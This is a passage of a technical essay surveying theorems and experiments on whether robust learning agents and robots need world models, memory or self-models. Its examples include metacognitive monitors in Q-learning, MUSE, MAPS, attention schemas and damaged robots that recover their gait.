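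In the proof, the agent must choose between two incompatible goals. For example, the robot could be told to attempt the kerb a hundred times and to commit in advance to getting over it either at most *k* times or more than *k* times. If it succeeds in about half its attempts, a competent robot will choose "more than" when *k* is 30 and "at most" when *k* is 70. The value of *k* at which it switches reveals its success rate.

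The result doesn't apply to agents whose goals concern only the next step. Richens and colleagues constructed one that is optimal for all such goals whatever the transition probabilities are, so its behaviour gives no information about those probabilities. Brooks's robots aren't quite like that, but they don't accept arbitrary multi-step goals either. The theorem also doesn't cover a machine with one fixed job, however robustly it does that job.

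Richens and colleagues trained agents in a small simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the researchers could still recover the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents mastered longer goals. So the link between competence and a world model doesn't seem to depend on perfect reliability, at least in small worlds.

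*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains language models to simulate the environments that other AI agents work in, cites the theorem by Richens and colleagues as establishing that world models are "necessary for general-purpose agents". That is a fair summary if "world model" means information contained in the agent's policy. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they haven't shown that the agent uses this information, for example to plan. An engineer who wants to add a separate world model needs another argument, because an agent without one can satisfy the theorem.

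The 2024 theorem is the more relevant of the two to robustness. Richens and colleagues show that coping with new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Suppose leaves and puddles tend to appear together on a street. To plan any route there, a robot needs to know how often they occur together, but not whether the leaves cause the puddles by blocking the drains. Once the council starts sweeping up the leaves, the robot needs to know that too.

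Neither theorem covers the delivery robot's slipping wheel, because a worn wheel changes what the robot's own commands do. The 2024 theorem allows changes but assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect its environment. In the 2025 theorem, actions can affect the environment, but their effects never change. A theorem that allowed for changing effects might well show that a robot needs some model of its body. Experiments with damaged robots test more directly whether it does.

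### What an agent must remember

In most real tasks the agent can't see everything that matters. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the 2025 result to such tasks. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a related result about memory. Nayebi's agent uses its history of observations and actions to bet on whether a given sequence of actions will lead to a given event. It needs to do well only on average over a range of bets.

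Suppose the delivery robot's camera shows the same ramp on two days. On the first day its wheel works properly and it has a 90% chance of getting up the ramp. On the second the wheel is slipping and the chance is 10%. If the robot's memory is in the same state on both days, it must bet the same way on both. It then wins half its bets on average, 44% fewer than the 90% it could have won. Any robot that does better must have its memory in a different state on each day.

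The hidden fact here is about the robot's body, so the result does show that the robot must carry information about itself. That information need not be a rich self-model, since implicit adaptation like that of Kumar and colleagues' walking robot could be enough to tell the two days apart. The bets also have to include the ramp. Nayebi stresses that what an agent must represent depends on the tasks that test it, and that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

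In a harder version of the bet, the robot is offered many lotteries with different known odds, and for each one it chooses between entering the lottery and betting on the ramp. To choose well each time, it has to act on how likely it is to get up the ramp, not only on whether success is more likely than failure. Nayebi proves that this probability can then be estimated from its choices. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of 1%, the typical (root-mean-square) error of the estimate is at most 15 percentage points.

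Of these results, this one probably comes closest to proving that some robust agents need a predictive self-model. A robot faces a similar choice between attempting the ramp and taking a detour whose chance of success is known. If it chooses well across detours with many different chances of success, its behaviour must contain graded predictions of what it can do. However, the theorem applies to the robot as a whole. If an engineer has added a separate module that estimates the chance of success, that module counts as part of the agent, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer a built-in self-model to an external monitor.

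### Telling one's own actions from other events

In *No Selves, No Consciousness*, Bennett (2026) makes a claim explicitly about a self. He considers an organism that updates an internal state after each episode and chooses its actions from that state. According to his theorem, if the organism can get better results by taking into account whether it caused an episode or only observed it, even when the recorded content is the same, its internal state must encode a tag that separates the two cases.

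The tag matters because observing a pattern and producing it give the robot different evidence. Suppose the delivery robot's log has the entry "bell rang, then gate opened" twenty times. If a porter always rang the bell on his way to open the gate, the bell may have no effect on the gate. If the robot rang the bell at randomly chosen times, the same twenty entries are good evidence that ringing opens the gate. If the log doesn't record who rang the bell, the robot can't distinguish these cases when it decides whether to ring.

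The reasoning resembles Wentworth's and Nayebi's. If an organism's actions depend only on its internal state, and it acts differently after two kinds of episode, its state must also differ after them. Read literally, Bennett's condition is too weak to support the claim, because an organism that could benefit from distinguishing the episodes might not distinguish them. The claim holds for organisms that actually benefit.

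Bennett has a good argument that some causal learning requires information about one's own actions, but that information can be a single bit attached to each log entry. Kumar and colleagues' controller takes its own recent commands as input, so it already has enough information to separate its own actions from other events. A reactive controller that doesn't learn from experience may not need the bit at all.

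Bennett uses "first-order self" more specifically, to mean the least restrictive description that fits every episode the organism caused and none that it only observed. His theorem about this self assumes that such a description exists and shows that it has no unnecessary conditions, so the theorem doesn't prove that a robust agent must have one.

Bennett's related experiment compares two ways of choosing among rules that fit the same data, one that prefers the least restrictive rule and one that prefers the shortest. The two made different choices in about 31% of tasks, and the least restrictive rule generalised better. This doesn't test whether the tag is needed either, which would require comparing learners that have it with otherwise identical learners that don't. Nayebi also notes that Bennett's wider framework depends on extra assumptions, including some about how agents represent things.

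Another of Bennett's theorems uses the word "self" broadly. A speaker must send one bit to a listener who may reverse it, but can send one test signal first. A speaker that uses the listener's response to the test can always succeed, while one that ignores it succeeds at most half the time. Bennett concludes that the speaker needs a "second-order self", but the speaker only needs to remember one response, which is information about the listener.

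### How limited training makes a task partly hidden

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, also found that an agent can need memory, even in tasks where nothing seems hidden. They studied reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. In a fully observed task, the current observation contains everything relevant, so some fixed rule from observations to actions does as well as any policy with a memory. They show that this no longer holds in general when the agent has to learn from limited data.

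They give the example of a robot that feeds otters in zoos. At each zoo it can find the otter enclosure by reading a hand-drawn map or by looking through the windows, which works 95% of the time. In the training zoos it learns to read every map perfectly, so the map is the better method. But it may misread maps in new zoos, and if it misreads more than 5% of them, it would do better to look through the windows, even though that was the worse method in every training zoo.

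Ghosh and colleagues formalize this with a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard mathematical description of acting when part of the situation is hidden. After training, many possible worlds are still consistent with the agent's data. In their version, the epistemic POMDP, each episode begins by drawing one of these worlds according to its probability given the data. The agent then acts without knowing which world was drawn. If the agent's initial probabilities are right, its average score in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected score in actual use.

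A gap in the agent's knowledge therefore has the same effect as a missing sensor. Early events in an episode are evidence about which world the agent is in, so the best policy generally depends on memory of them. If the agent can't remember them, the best policy is generally random.

In one experiment, Ghosh and colleagues used DQN, a standard RL method, to train an agent to name the item of clothing in a picture. The agent could keep guessing until it was right. On new pictures, it either guessed correctly the first time or repeated the same wrong guess forever.

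A smaller version of the task shows how much memory helps. Suppose one of three answers is right, and the agent's training justifies giving them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the agent always guesses the most likely answer, it succeeds on the first try 60% of the time and never succeeds the other 40%.

A memoryless agent can avoid getting stuck by guessing at random. If it picks an answer with probability *q* each time, it needs 1/*q* guesses on average when that answer is right. Its overall average is

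0.6/*q*₁ + 0.3/*q*₂ + 0.1/*q*₃,

where the three *q*s add up to 1. This is smallest when each *q* is proportional to the square root of the answer's probability, which means guessing the three answers about 47%, 33% and 19% of the time. The average is then (√0.6 + √0.3 + √0.1)², or about 2.68 guesses.

An agent that remembers its failures can try the answers in order of probability and never repeat one. It needs one guess 60% of the time, two 30% of the time and three 10% of the time, so it averages 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.5 guesses.

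| Policy | Average number of guesses | Chance of never being right |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the likeliest answer | No finite average | 40% |
| Guess at random with equal chances | 3 | 0 |
| Guess at random with the best chances | 2.68 | 0 |
| Try each answer once, likeliest first | 1.5 | 0 |

Memory also protects the agent when its probabilities are wrong. Suppose conditions change and the true probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the reverse of what the agent learned. The fixed guess fails 90% of the time, and the random policy needs about 4.2 guesses on average. The agent with a memory needs 2.5 on average and never more than three. But memory helps only if the agent gets reliable feedback after each guess and can survive its mistakes, so it would not help if a wrong guess meant eating a poisonous mushroom.

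Ghosh and colleagues also built a practical method, LEEP, that has no such memory. It trains four policies on overlapping samples of a video game's training levels, keeps them similar, and combines them so that an action stays likely if any of the four gives it a high probability. When the policies favour different actions, the combined policy acts more randomly. On new levels, LEEP clearly beat a standard method in three games out of four and matched it in the other. Ghosh and colleagues call LEEP a crude approximation to the ideal, but it shows that an agent can get some of the benefit of taking uncertainty into account without memory or an explicit self-model.

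### Is a memory of failures a self-model?

The guessing agent's memory is a record of its own actions and their results, so it is self-awareness in a very thin sense. But the agent learns from the record only that certain answers are wrong, and it could learn the same thing by watching someone else make those guesses. The agent also can't use the record to predict its own behaviour or performance, so the record isn't a self-model in the sense used here.

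The agent doesn't even need to record its failures. The game continues only after a wrong guess, so an agent that counts the turns and gives the first answer on turn one, the second on turn two and the third on turn three does equally well. If wrong answers disappeared from the screen, a purely reactive agent would also average 1.5 guesses by picking the likeliest answer still showing. Brooks would presumably say that this agent was using the world as its memory.

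The probabilities are a better candidate for a self-model than the memory, because they describe what the agent's training has left uncertain. But the agent needs only a ranking of the answers to guess in the best order, and it could have learned that ranking for each kind of picture without estimating how often it will be right.

That changes if the agent can also ask a person for the answer, and asking counts as 1.7 guesses. For the picture above it should guess, because it expects to need only 1.5 guesses. For a picture with three almost equally likely answers it would need about two, so it should ask at once. The ranking of the answers could be the same for both pictures, so to choose well the agent needs some information about how many guesses it will need. It might calculate that number from a self-model or rely on a surface feature such as blur, which would mislead it on sharp but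 unfamiliar pictures.

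## Do learning agents that monitor themselves recover better from change?

An engineer can't use proofs about what a robust agent must contain to determine whether adding a self-monitor to a particular agent will help. In 2006 the Maryland group tested their metacognitive loop by changing the conditions for a simple learner with and without a monitor. The experiment is still unusually easy to interpret because the monitors are a few lines of rules.

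### Twenty-two changes in a small grid

Anderson and colleagues used a learner that moves one square at a time on an 8-by-8 grid. Two opposite corners hold rewards, either of which may be negative. Whenever the learner reaches a reward, it restarts from a random square. It tries to collect as much reward per step as it can.

The learner uses Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. It keeps a table with one number for each action in each square, estimating how much reward will follow. After every step it corrects one entry:

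new value = old value + 0.5 × (reward + 0.9 × best value in the next square − old value).

Suppose every entry starts at 0, and a step right from some square earns a reward of 10. If we ignore whatever comes after the reward, the entry for that step becomes 5 the first time and 7.5 the second. When the learner next enters that square from a neighbouring one, the entry for that move rises from 0 to 0.5 × 0.9 × 7.5, or about 3.4. Repeated updates spread the values backwards until the highest-valued action in every square leads towards a reward. The learner usually takes the action with the highest value, but 5% of the time it picks one at random so that it keeps exploring.

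After 10,000 steps the learner had a good policy, or rule for choosing actions. Anderson and colleagues then abruptly changed the rewards and ran it for another 10,000 steps. They tried 22 changes and ran each one 20 times. In the mildest, corners worth 19 and 21 swapped values. In the most severe, corners worth 10 and −10 swapped, so the old policy was wrong in every square. The score was the learner's average reward per step as a share of the theoretical ideal, which a learner can't quite reach while it still explores.

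They estimated the size of each change as

*T*/16 + 3*V*₊ + *V*₋,

where *T* is the number of squares in which the best direction changes, *V*₊ the number of penalties that become rewards, and *V*₋ the number of rewards that become penalties. The severe swap has size 64/16 + 3 + 1 = 8, and the mild one has size 0. A penalty that becomes a reward counts most because the learner has learned to keep away from it. Even from a square next to that corner, the chance of stepping in at random is only 0.05 × 1/4, or about 1.3%. The standard learner did worse the larger the change was, with a correlation of −0.85.

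### What the monitors added

The simplest monitor made the learner discard its policy and start again whenever it failed to get the expected reward three times in a row. Anderson and colleagues divided the monitored learner's score by the standard learner's and found that this ratio rose with the size of the change (R = 0.79). It rose because a learner that keeps its old table has more to unlearn after a large change, while one that starts from nothing does about equally well whatever has changed.

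The simple monitor did harm after small changes. When the 19 and the 21 swapped places, the old policy was still almost perfect, but the monitored learner discarded 10,000 steps of learning. The rule could also be slow to respond after the severe swap. A learner that has met a penalty once or twice in a corner that used to give a reward will avoid that corner, so it may not have its third surprise for a long time.

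The group then tried four other monitors. The "sensitive" one also reacted when rewards took three times as long as expected or when average reward fell to 85% of its expected level. It detected severe changes sooner but overreacted to minor ones, and in some runs it went through three or four policies. Two others kept the old policy and raised the share of random steps to 80%. One held it there for 2,000 steps, while the other lowered it over the same period. The most elaborate monitor scored each surprise by seriousness. It discarded the policy only if three surprises totaled more than seven points, and otherwise explored more for a while.

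| Learner | Average score after the change | Score in the last 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, no monitor | 0.530 | 0.60 |
| Simplest monitor | 0.545 | not given |
| Sensitive monitor | 0.546 | 0.64 |
| More exploration, fixed | 0.510 | 0.70 |
| More exploration, declining | 0.526 | 0.66 |
| Most elaborate monitor | 0.567 | not given |

The simplest monitor improved the average by about 3% and the most elaborate by about 7%. These gains are modest, are reported without margins of error, and depend on the mix of changes. If most changes had been small, the learner with no monitor would have beaten the one with the simplest monitor. The results also depend on how long the learner has to use what it finds out. The two learners that explored heavily did worse over the whole period but were ahead by the end.

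The experiment compared resources fairly, since all the learners took the same number of steps and the monitors needed almost no extra computing. It also tested a real shift, though only in the rewards; the board and the effects of the actions stayed the same. But it didn't include a competing method without a monitor, such as a learner that always explores a little more or one that starts afresh on a fixed schedule. Anderson and colleagues mention Tsumori and Ozawa (2003), whose learner detects a change in its environment and recalls a stored policy if it has met that environment before. They think a learner should also monitor its own performance, but they didn't test the two approaches against each other.

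The monitors are also a limited form of self-awareness, since an outside program could apply the same rules. The best result came from grading surprises, a method the designers devised.

### Helpful but not necessary

Anderson and colleagues, the leading advocates of self-monitoring, concede that monitoring was helpful in these experiments but not necessary. A Q-learner never stops correcting its table or taking random steps, so changes in the rewards eventually affect what it does. The monitor can shorten the delay.

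The group expected monitoring to matter more for machines that can't keep learning in use. Constant learning can make a system drift, as when a long run of borderline examples shifts its idea of a category. Random actions can be disastrous in some settings, and the group notes that NASA discourages departures from established protocols for this reason. A machine with a fixed policy will repeat a mistake until something intervenes. Many neural networks are fixed in this way because engineers stop changing them after training. The grid experiments therefore tested monitoring in a setting where it could help relatively little.

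The group's earlier work on a program that moves trains in response to typed requests shows a different sort of need. If a user asked the original version to send "the Boston train" to New York, rejected the train it chose and repeated the request, it sent the same train again. The improved version kept a record of how it had interpreted the request. It detected the contradiction and chose another train in Boston, or asked for the train's name if there was no other train there. More practice at moving trains would not have fixed the original program's mistake. But a rule against repeating a rejected action would also have stopped it from sending the same train, and that rule requires only the kind of memory that lets a guessing agent avoid repeating its wrong answers.

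### When an alarm pays for itself

The condition *D* × *V* > *F* × *I* follows from comparing two learners that are identical except for the monitor. Let *P* be the total reward that the unmonitored learner collects over some period. The two behave in the same way until the first alarm. If the alarm is false, the monitored learner disturbs a good policy, and its reward drops until it has relearned what it knew. On a graph of reward over time, the area between the two curves is the cost of that false alarm, and *I* is the average cost. If the alarm is correct, the monitored learner should recover sooner, and *V* is the average area it gains. After *F* false alarms and *D* correct ones, its total is

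*P* − *F* × *I* + *D* × *V*.

This is larger than *P* exactly when *D* × *V* is larger than *F* × *I*. The derivation treats alarms as independent, so responding to one doesn't change the harm or benefit of responding to the next.

*V* can be negative even for a perfect detector. When the 19 and the 21 changed places, the simplest monitor correctly detected a change, but its response made things worse.

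A small increase in noise can cause many more false alarms. In the grid, each corner gave the same reward every time. Suppose instead that rewards sometimes fail to appear by chance. Over 10,000 visits to a corner, the simplest monitor will raise about 1.2 false alarms if 5% of rewards fail, and about 9 if 10% fail. Doubling the noise multiplies the false alarms by more than seven because the alarm goes off only after three failures in a row, and each failure is now twice as likely. Suppose also that 3 real changes occur during those visits, and that a correct alarm gains 200 points of reward while a false one loses 100.

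| Rewards that fail by chance | False alarms | Gain from correct alarms | Loss from false alarms | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 | 600 | 120 | +480 |
| 10% | 9 | 600 | 900 | −300 |

The same monitor, facing the same real changes, goes from clearly useful to clearly harmful. Its designer could fix this by requiring four failures in a row before it signals a change. At 10% noise, this reduces the false alarms to about 0.9 and the loss to 90 points, though the monitor detects each real change slightly later. But the designer has to know roughly how noisy the world will be, and a monitor tuned for one noise level is itself vulnerable to distribution shift.

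The condition leaves out the computing needed to run the monitor. Anderson and colleagues account for this by dividing performance by the resources used and multiplying by the relative value of performance and resources. That relative value is the same for both learners, so it can't affect which one scores higher. It is simpler to require that *D* × *V* − *F* × *I* exceed the value of the extra computing the monitor uses. The monitor used almost no extra computing in the grid, but it uses a substantial amount in many later systems.

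### Predicting one's own success

In *Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)*, Valiente and Pilly (2024) replaced hand-written rules with a learned estimate of competence. A MUSE agent includes a network that predicts whether the agent will succeed at its current task, and the agent chooses actions that raise the predicted chance of success. The network is a narrow predictive self-model that the agent uses for control.

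MUSE comes in two versions. The first extends Dreamer-v3, a learning agent that trains a simulator of its environment and practises inside it. The MUSE agent and plain Dreamer-v3 both learned ten tasks with a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer and closing a window. They then had 20 attempts at each of ten new tasks, including pulling a lever and pressing a button on a coffee machine. Before each action, the MUSE agent simulates ten steps ahead. At each simulated step, it adjusts its internal description of the situation to raise its estimated chance of success, and its ordinary policy then acts on the adjusted description. MUSE solved seven of the ten new tasks, and plain Dreamer-v3 solved none.

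This is a real test of shift because the new tasks had different goals and rewards, but the two agents didn't have equal resources. MUSE does extra computing before every action and learns from a simulator signal that indicates whether the task has succeeded, which plain Dreamer-v3 doesn't use. Some of MUSE's advantage may come from better information about the tasks rather than from self-knowledge.

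Valiente and Pilly also report that MUSE predicted success or failure on the new tasks with 92% accuracy, against 39% for Dreamer-v3. The 39% figure means little. Dreamer-v3 doesn't predict success, so they counted its above-median estimates of future reward as predictions of success. Half the estimates always fall in that group, so an agent that fails every task will score only about 50%, however good its estimates are.

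The second version is a language-model agent for ALFWorld, a text game about household chores such as cleaning a bowl and putting it in a cabinet. At each step the agent writes five possible continuations. A separate network estimates each one's chance of success, and the agent takes the first action of the highest-scoring continuation. Valiente and Pilly tested it on 134 new chores against ReAct, which alternates reasoning and action, and Reflexion, which also writes notes about its past failures.

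| Agent | New chores solved before practice | After five practice attempts at each |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 35% | 35% |
| Reflexion | 45% | 51% |
| MUSE | 84% | 90% |

The gap is large, but most of it probably doesn't come from self-assessment. Before practice, MUSE already solved 84% of the new chores, although its success predictor was right about them only 60% of the time. Practice raised the predictor's accuracy to 85% and the agent's success rate by six points. Reflexion, which has no such predictor, also gained six points from practice.

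Training is a more likely explanation for much of the gap. Valiente and Pilly further trained MUSE's language model on successful attempts at 140 other chores, and say this helped it outperform the other two agents, which relied on prompting. MUSE also generated five continuations at each step. A fair control would use the same trained model but choose among its five continuations at random.

MUSE's relative lead over Reflexion was larger with weaker language models, at 55% to 9% with the smallest. Valiente and Pilly think this suggests that metacognition matters most when the underlying model is weak, but one would equally expect this result if extra training helps weak models most.

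### A second network that places bets

*Metacognitive Architecture for Perceptual and Social Systems* (Vargas Mazuera, 2025) separates the parts more carefully. Its system, MAPS, has a main network that does the task and a small second network that bets on how well the main one is doing. In the game experiments, a high bet is correct if the latest reward is above its recent average. Errors in the bets also adjust the main network during training, but the bets don't directly affect which action the agent takes. In Nelson and Narens's terms, this is monitoring with very little control.

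MAPS also has a cascade, which processes each input 50 times so that activity in the main network builds up gradually. The cascade has nothing to do with self-monitoring, so the relevant results are those for each component alone. Vargas Mazuera tested the components on five simplified Atari games, with a million training steps and three runs for each design. The table gives average scores in validation games. The basic learner is DQN, a neural-network form of Q-learning, and the last column shows a standard alternative that learns a policy and an estimate of future reward together.

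| Game | Basic learner | Second network only | Cascade only | Both (MAPS) | Actor-critic rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| Asterix | 2.5 | 5.5 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Breakout | 6.1 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 8.1 | 11.7 |
| Space Invaders | 19.7 | 21.0 | 29.6 | 26.8 | 59.3 |
| Freeway | 29.0 | 25.0 | 32.6 | 34.2 | 0.2 |

The second network did little on its own. Its one apparent success was in Asterix, where the thesis counts a t-score of 2.22 as significant, but with three runs on each side the usual two-sided test requires 2.78. The second network seemed to help more when added to a learner that already had the cascade, raising the average score in four of five games, clearly so in Seaquest and Asterix. In Seaquest neither component helped alone, but the two together more than doubled the score. This is the best evidence in the thesis that the bets are useful,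 though it rests on very few runs.

MAPS and the basic learner had nearly the same number of parameters, but MAPS took much longer to train. In these games the second network alone added about 7% to the training time, the cascade alone about 660%, and the two together about 890%. The actor-critic learner took 37% less time than the basic learner. It scored more than twice as high as MAPS in Space Invaders and also scored higher in Breakout, but it scored lower in the other three games. Vargas Mazuera nevertheless describes MAPS as superior in all five, because he compares t-scores. A t-score measures how clearly a result stands out from the variation between runs, so a small, steady improvement can have a higher t-score than a large, variable one.

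None of these games tested a shift, since the agents trained and were scored on the same game. In a further experiment, the learners played four games in sequence, and Vargas Mazuera measured how much of their earlier skill survived. The learners had a frozen copy of the previous network to imitate and a penalty for changing their weights too much. In preliminary tests, learners with the second network kept 45% of their earlier score on average after one new game, with wide variation between tests. After two or more new games, performance fell to about the level of random play. So the bets may slow forgetting a little, but they don't prevent it.

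Results for several agents acting together are even less stable. A short account of MAPS in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) highlights Territory Inside Out as a game where the system did well, but in the thesis, MAPS scored 48 in that game and the basic learner scored 58.

### A model of one's own attention

Some researchers have given agents a model of a single internal process. According to attention schema theory, the brain controls its attention with the help of a simplified model of what it is attending to. *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent* (Wilterson and Graziano, 2021) tests this idea with an agent that has to catch a falling ball. Random black dots fill the screen and hide the ball, except inside a small window that the agent can move. A second display always shows the agent where its window is.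 When the agent was trained without this display, it was worse at learning the task.

The display shows the agent's own state, so the result favours self-awareness in the functional sense. But the display is also an extra sensor, like a gauge that shows which way a camera is pointing, so it isn't surprising that an agent does worse without one.

Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, tested whether an agent would build a model of its own attention without being given one. Their agent had a spare display with a black square that it could move freely, independently of its attention window. The agent learned to use the square as a rough marker of where its attention was, and scored 3.74 out of 4 points for following the ball and 1.73 out of 2 for catching it. An agent given an exact copy of the window's position did no better.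 When Piefke and colleagues made the square move at random, the scores fell to 0.93 and −0.03. An agent that trained for about as long without the square also failed.

The agents therefore had similar amounts of training but different information. Piefke and colleagues had removed the store of past images that the original agent used, so the square also gave their agent somewhere to keep track of its past movements. The experiment doesn't show whether an ordinary memory would have worked as well.

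The square helped most when noise turned about half the screen black, and much less when the screen outside the window was completely clear or completely black. On a completely black screen, the window is the only clear patch, so the agent can see where it is attending. This fits Brooks's idea of using the world as its own model. It also suggests a limit to that idea, which is that a model of its own state helps an agent to the extent that the agent can't observe that state in the world. However, Piefke and colleagues trained only one agent at each noise level and tested it at that same level, so they didn't test what happens when the noise changes after training, which is the case that matters for robustness.

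Later work has mostly moved to predicting and cooperating with other agents, which is a different problem from coping with changed conditions. *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (Liu, Bolotta and colleagues, 2023) gave groups of learning agents models of attention, and in preliminary results a version with its own recurrent memory did best. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (Farrell, Ziman and Graziano, 2024) found that an agent with such a model was better at judging what other agents were attending to, and that its own attention was easier for others to judge. Pairs of these agents also did better at painting a scene together. The researchers ruled out a general increase in network complexity as the cause, a control that many studies of self-monitoring lack.

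In 2026, Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues wrote in *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness* that attention schemas had consistently improved artificial networks in cooperative tasks. Their evidence includes the two ball-catching studies, although each of those involved only one agent.

### Networks that predict their own activity

Premakumar and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, studied a more basic kind of self-model. They trained networks on three classification tasks and also trained them to predict their own internal activity. A network can improve at this prediction either by predicting more accurately or by making its activity easier to predict.

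The networks became simpler. Their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, fell into a narrower range, and their real log canonical threshold, a measure of effective complexity, was lower. The more the researchers emphasized self-prediction during training, the simpler the networks became.

This could matter for robustness, because simpler networks are often less prone to overfitting. But the benefit Premakumar and colleagues report is lower complexity, which does not guarantee better performance under a distribution shift. A network can also be too simple: if its internal activity never changed, it would predict itself perfectly but could not classify anything. Engineers can already simplify networks with less computation, for example by penalising large weights. A fair test would therefore compare self-prediction with a penalty that produces equally simple networks, and measure how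 well both perform after the data changes.

If self-prediction did perform best in that test, it would support a different claim from the Maryland group's. Their learner needs its monitor while it runs. A self-predicting network becomes simpler during training, so it would presumably keep the benefit even if an engineer removed the part that makes the predictions before deployment.

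## Can a damaged robot recover without a model of its body?

When a robot loses part of a leg, its commands no longer have their usual effects. The theorems of Richens and colleagues don't cover this kind of change. Roboticists have tried three main ways to get a damaged robot moving again. The robot can work out what has happened to its body and plan a new gait. It can try different gaits until one works, without diagnosing the damage. Or it can use a controller trained on so many simulated bodies that it adjusts within seconds.

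### Working out what has broken

In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a four-legged robot that infers the shape of its own body. It had eight motorised joints, a sensor for the angle of each joint, and two tilt sensors. At the start it had no information about how its parts fitted together, and its models could arrange eight limbs in any flat pattern, including a single chain. The robot then went through these steps:

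1. It makes a random movement and records how its body tilts.
2. It searches for 15 simulated bodies that would have tilted in much the same way.
3. It finds a movement for which the 15 simulated bodies predict very different tilts, and performs it.
4. It improves the 15 models using all the results so far, then returns to step 3.
5. After 16 movements, it takes the most accurate model, searches in simulation for a way to walk forward, and carries it out.

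Step 3 saves physical tests. If all 15 models predict the same tilt, performing the movement can't show which of them are wrong.

Bongard and colleagues compared this method with two versions that moved at random. One made all 16 movements before building its models. The other alternated between moving and modelling, as the full method does. All three used the same number of movements and roughly 250,000 simulations, and the team ran each 30 times. They then repeated the comparison after the robot had lost the lower part of one leg. This time the models kept the body's layout fixed and varied only limb lengths.

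| Result | Random, modelling at the end | Random, modelling throughout | Movements chosen by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with the correct body layout | 7 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Average model error before damage | 9.6 cm | 9.7 cm | 7.3 cm |
| Average error in the length of the broken leg | 5.6 cm | 4.6 cm | 2.2 cm |

The difference between 13 and 8 correct layouts could be due to chance. The result after the damage is much clearer, although an error of 2.2 cm is still large for a leg that was 9.7 cm long.

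Even the best method got the layout wrong in more than half of its runs, and the robot cannot check its model against the truth. It can, however, measure how much its models disagree. Across the 30 runs, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.425 with the actual error, so it is a useful but weak warning that accounts for only about 18% of the variation in rank. Bongard and colleagues picked the run whose models agreed most, and used its best model for the walking tests and as the starting point after the damage. The recovery results are therefore for a robot that began with an unusually good self-model.

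The robot used this model to plan 30 gaits. These moved it forward far more consistently than 30 random movements did, though not always as far as the model predicted. After the damage, the robot planned a new gait and could move forward again.

The experiment shows that a robot learns more about its body if it chooses its tests well. Because both of the rival versions also built self-models, it doesn't show that a robot with a self-model recovers better than one without. For that claim, Bongard and colleagues relied on earlier work in which robots without internal models needed hundreds or thousands of physical tests. They traced the idea that robots might model themselves to a 1992 paper by Rodney Brooks, who is known for arguing against internal models.

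### Learning where the old model fails

A damaged robot can use a self-model without updating it to match the damage. In *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (2013), Koos, Cully and Mouret objected that Bongard's method can waste tests on parts of the body that don't matter for walking. They also pointed out that a gait that works in simulation may fail on the real robot even when the model is accurate.

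Their six-legged robot keeps using a simulation of its intact body even after damage. It tries a few gaits and compares how each performs in simulation and in reality. If the middle left leg has come off, gaits that rely on it will do much worse in reality than in simulation, while gaits that hardly use it will do about equally well in both. The robot learns to predict the size of this gap for gaits it hasn't tried. It then searches for a gait that is fast in simulation and has a small predicted gap, without ever identifying the missing leg.

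Koos and colleagues tested their method on an 18-motor robot with missing legs, broken legs or disabled motors. With 25 physical tests over 20 minutes, it did consistently better than Bongard's method and two forms of direct trial and error. Such head-to-head tests of two ways to recover are rare. However, the researchers were testing their own method, and Bongard's was at some disadvantage because the robot had more than twice as many motors as the one it was built for. The result is still evidence that a robot can recover without diagnosing the damage, but it isn't evidence against self-models, because the winning method also used one.

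### Trial and error with a map

Two of the same researchers then reduced the number of tests further. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) gave a six-legged robot a large collection of gaits to choose from after damage. They sorted the gaits by the share of time each leg touches the ground, rounded to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. With six legs, this gives 5⁶ = 15,625 types of gait.

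Before the robot goes into use, a program simulates it walking. The program repeatedly takes a gait it has already found, changes it at random, and keeps the new version if it is the fastest of its type so far. Simulating 40 million gaits took about two weeks on one computer and produced a map of some 13,000 gaits, each with a predicted speed. The team had expected the program to find no gait in which the feet never touch the ground, but according to their press material for *Robots that can adapt like animals*, it found one in which the robot turns onto its back and crawls on its elbows.

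After damage, the robot needs to detect only that it has slowed down. It tries a gait that the map rates highly, measures its speed, and corrects the map. After one test, if we ignore measurement noise, the correction is

new prediction for a gait = its speed on the map + *k* × (measured speed of the tested gait − that gait's speed on the map),

where *k* is close to 1 for gaits that use the legs in much the same way as the tested one, and close to 0 for very different gaits.

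Suppose the map predicts 0.30 metres per second for gait A, but the damaged robot reaches only 0.05, a shortfall of 0.25. The map predicts 0.29 for gait B, which resembles A (*k* = 0.8), so B's prediction falls to 0.29 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.09. Gait C keeps the broken leg in the air (*k* = 0.1), so its prediction falls only from 0.26 to 0.235. The robot therefore skips B and tries C. One failed test has in effect ruled out the gaits most like A. The method also favours gaits whose speed is still uncertain, so that the search doesn't settle too early. The search stops when a tested gait is faster than 90% of the best speed still predicted for any gait.

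Cully and colleagues ran 40 experiments for each condition. The table compares the median speed, in metres per second, with that of a standard hand-designed gait.

| Condition | Standard gait | Gait the robot found |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg half its length | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
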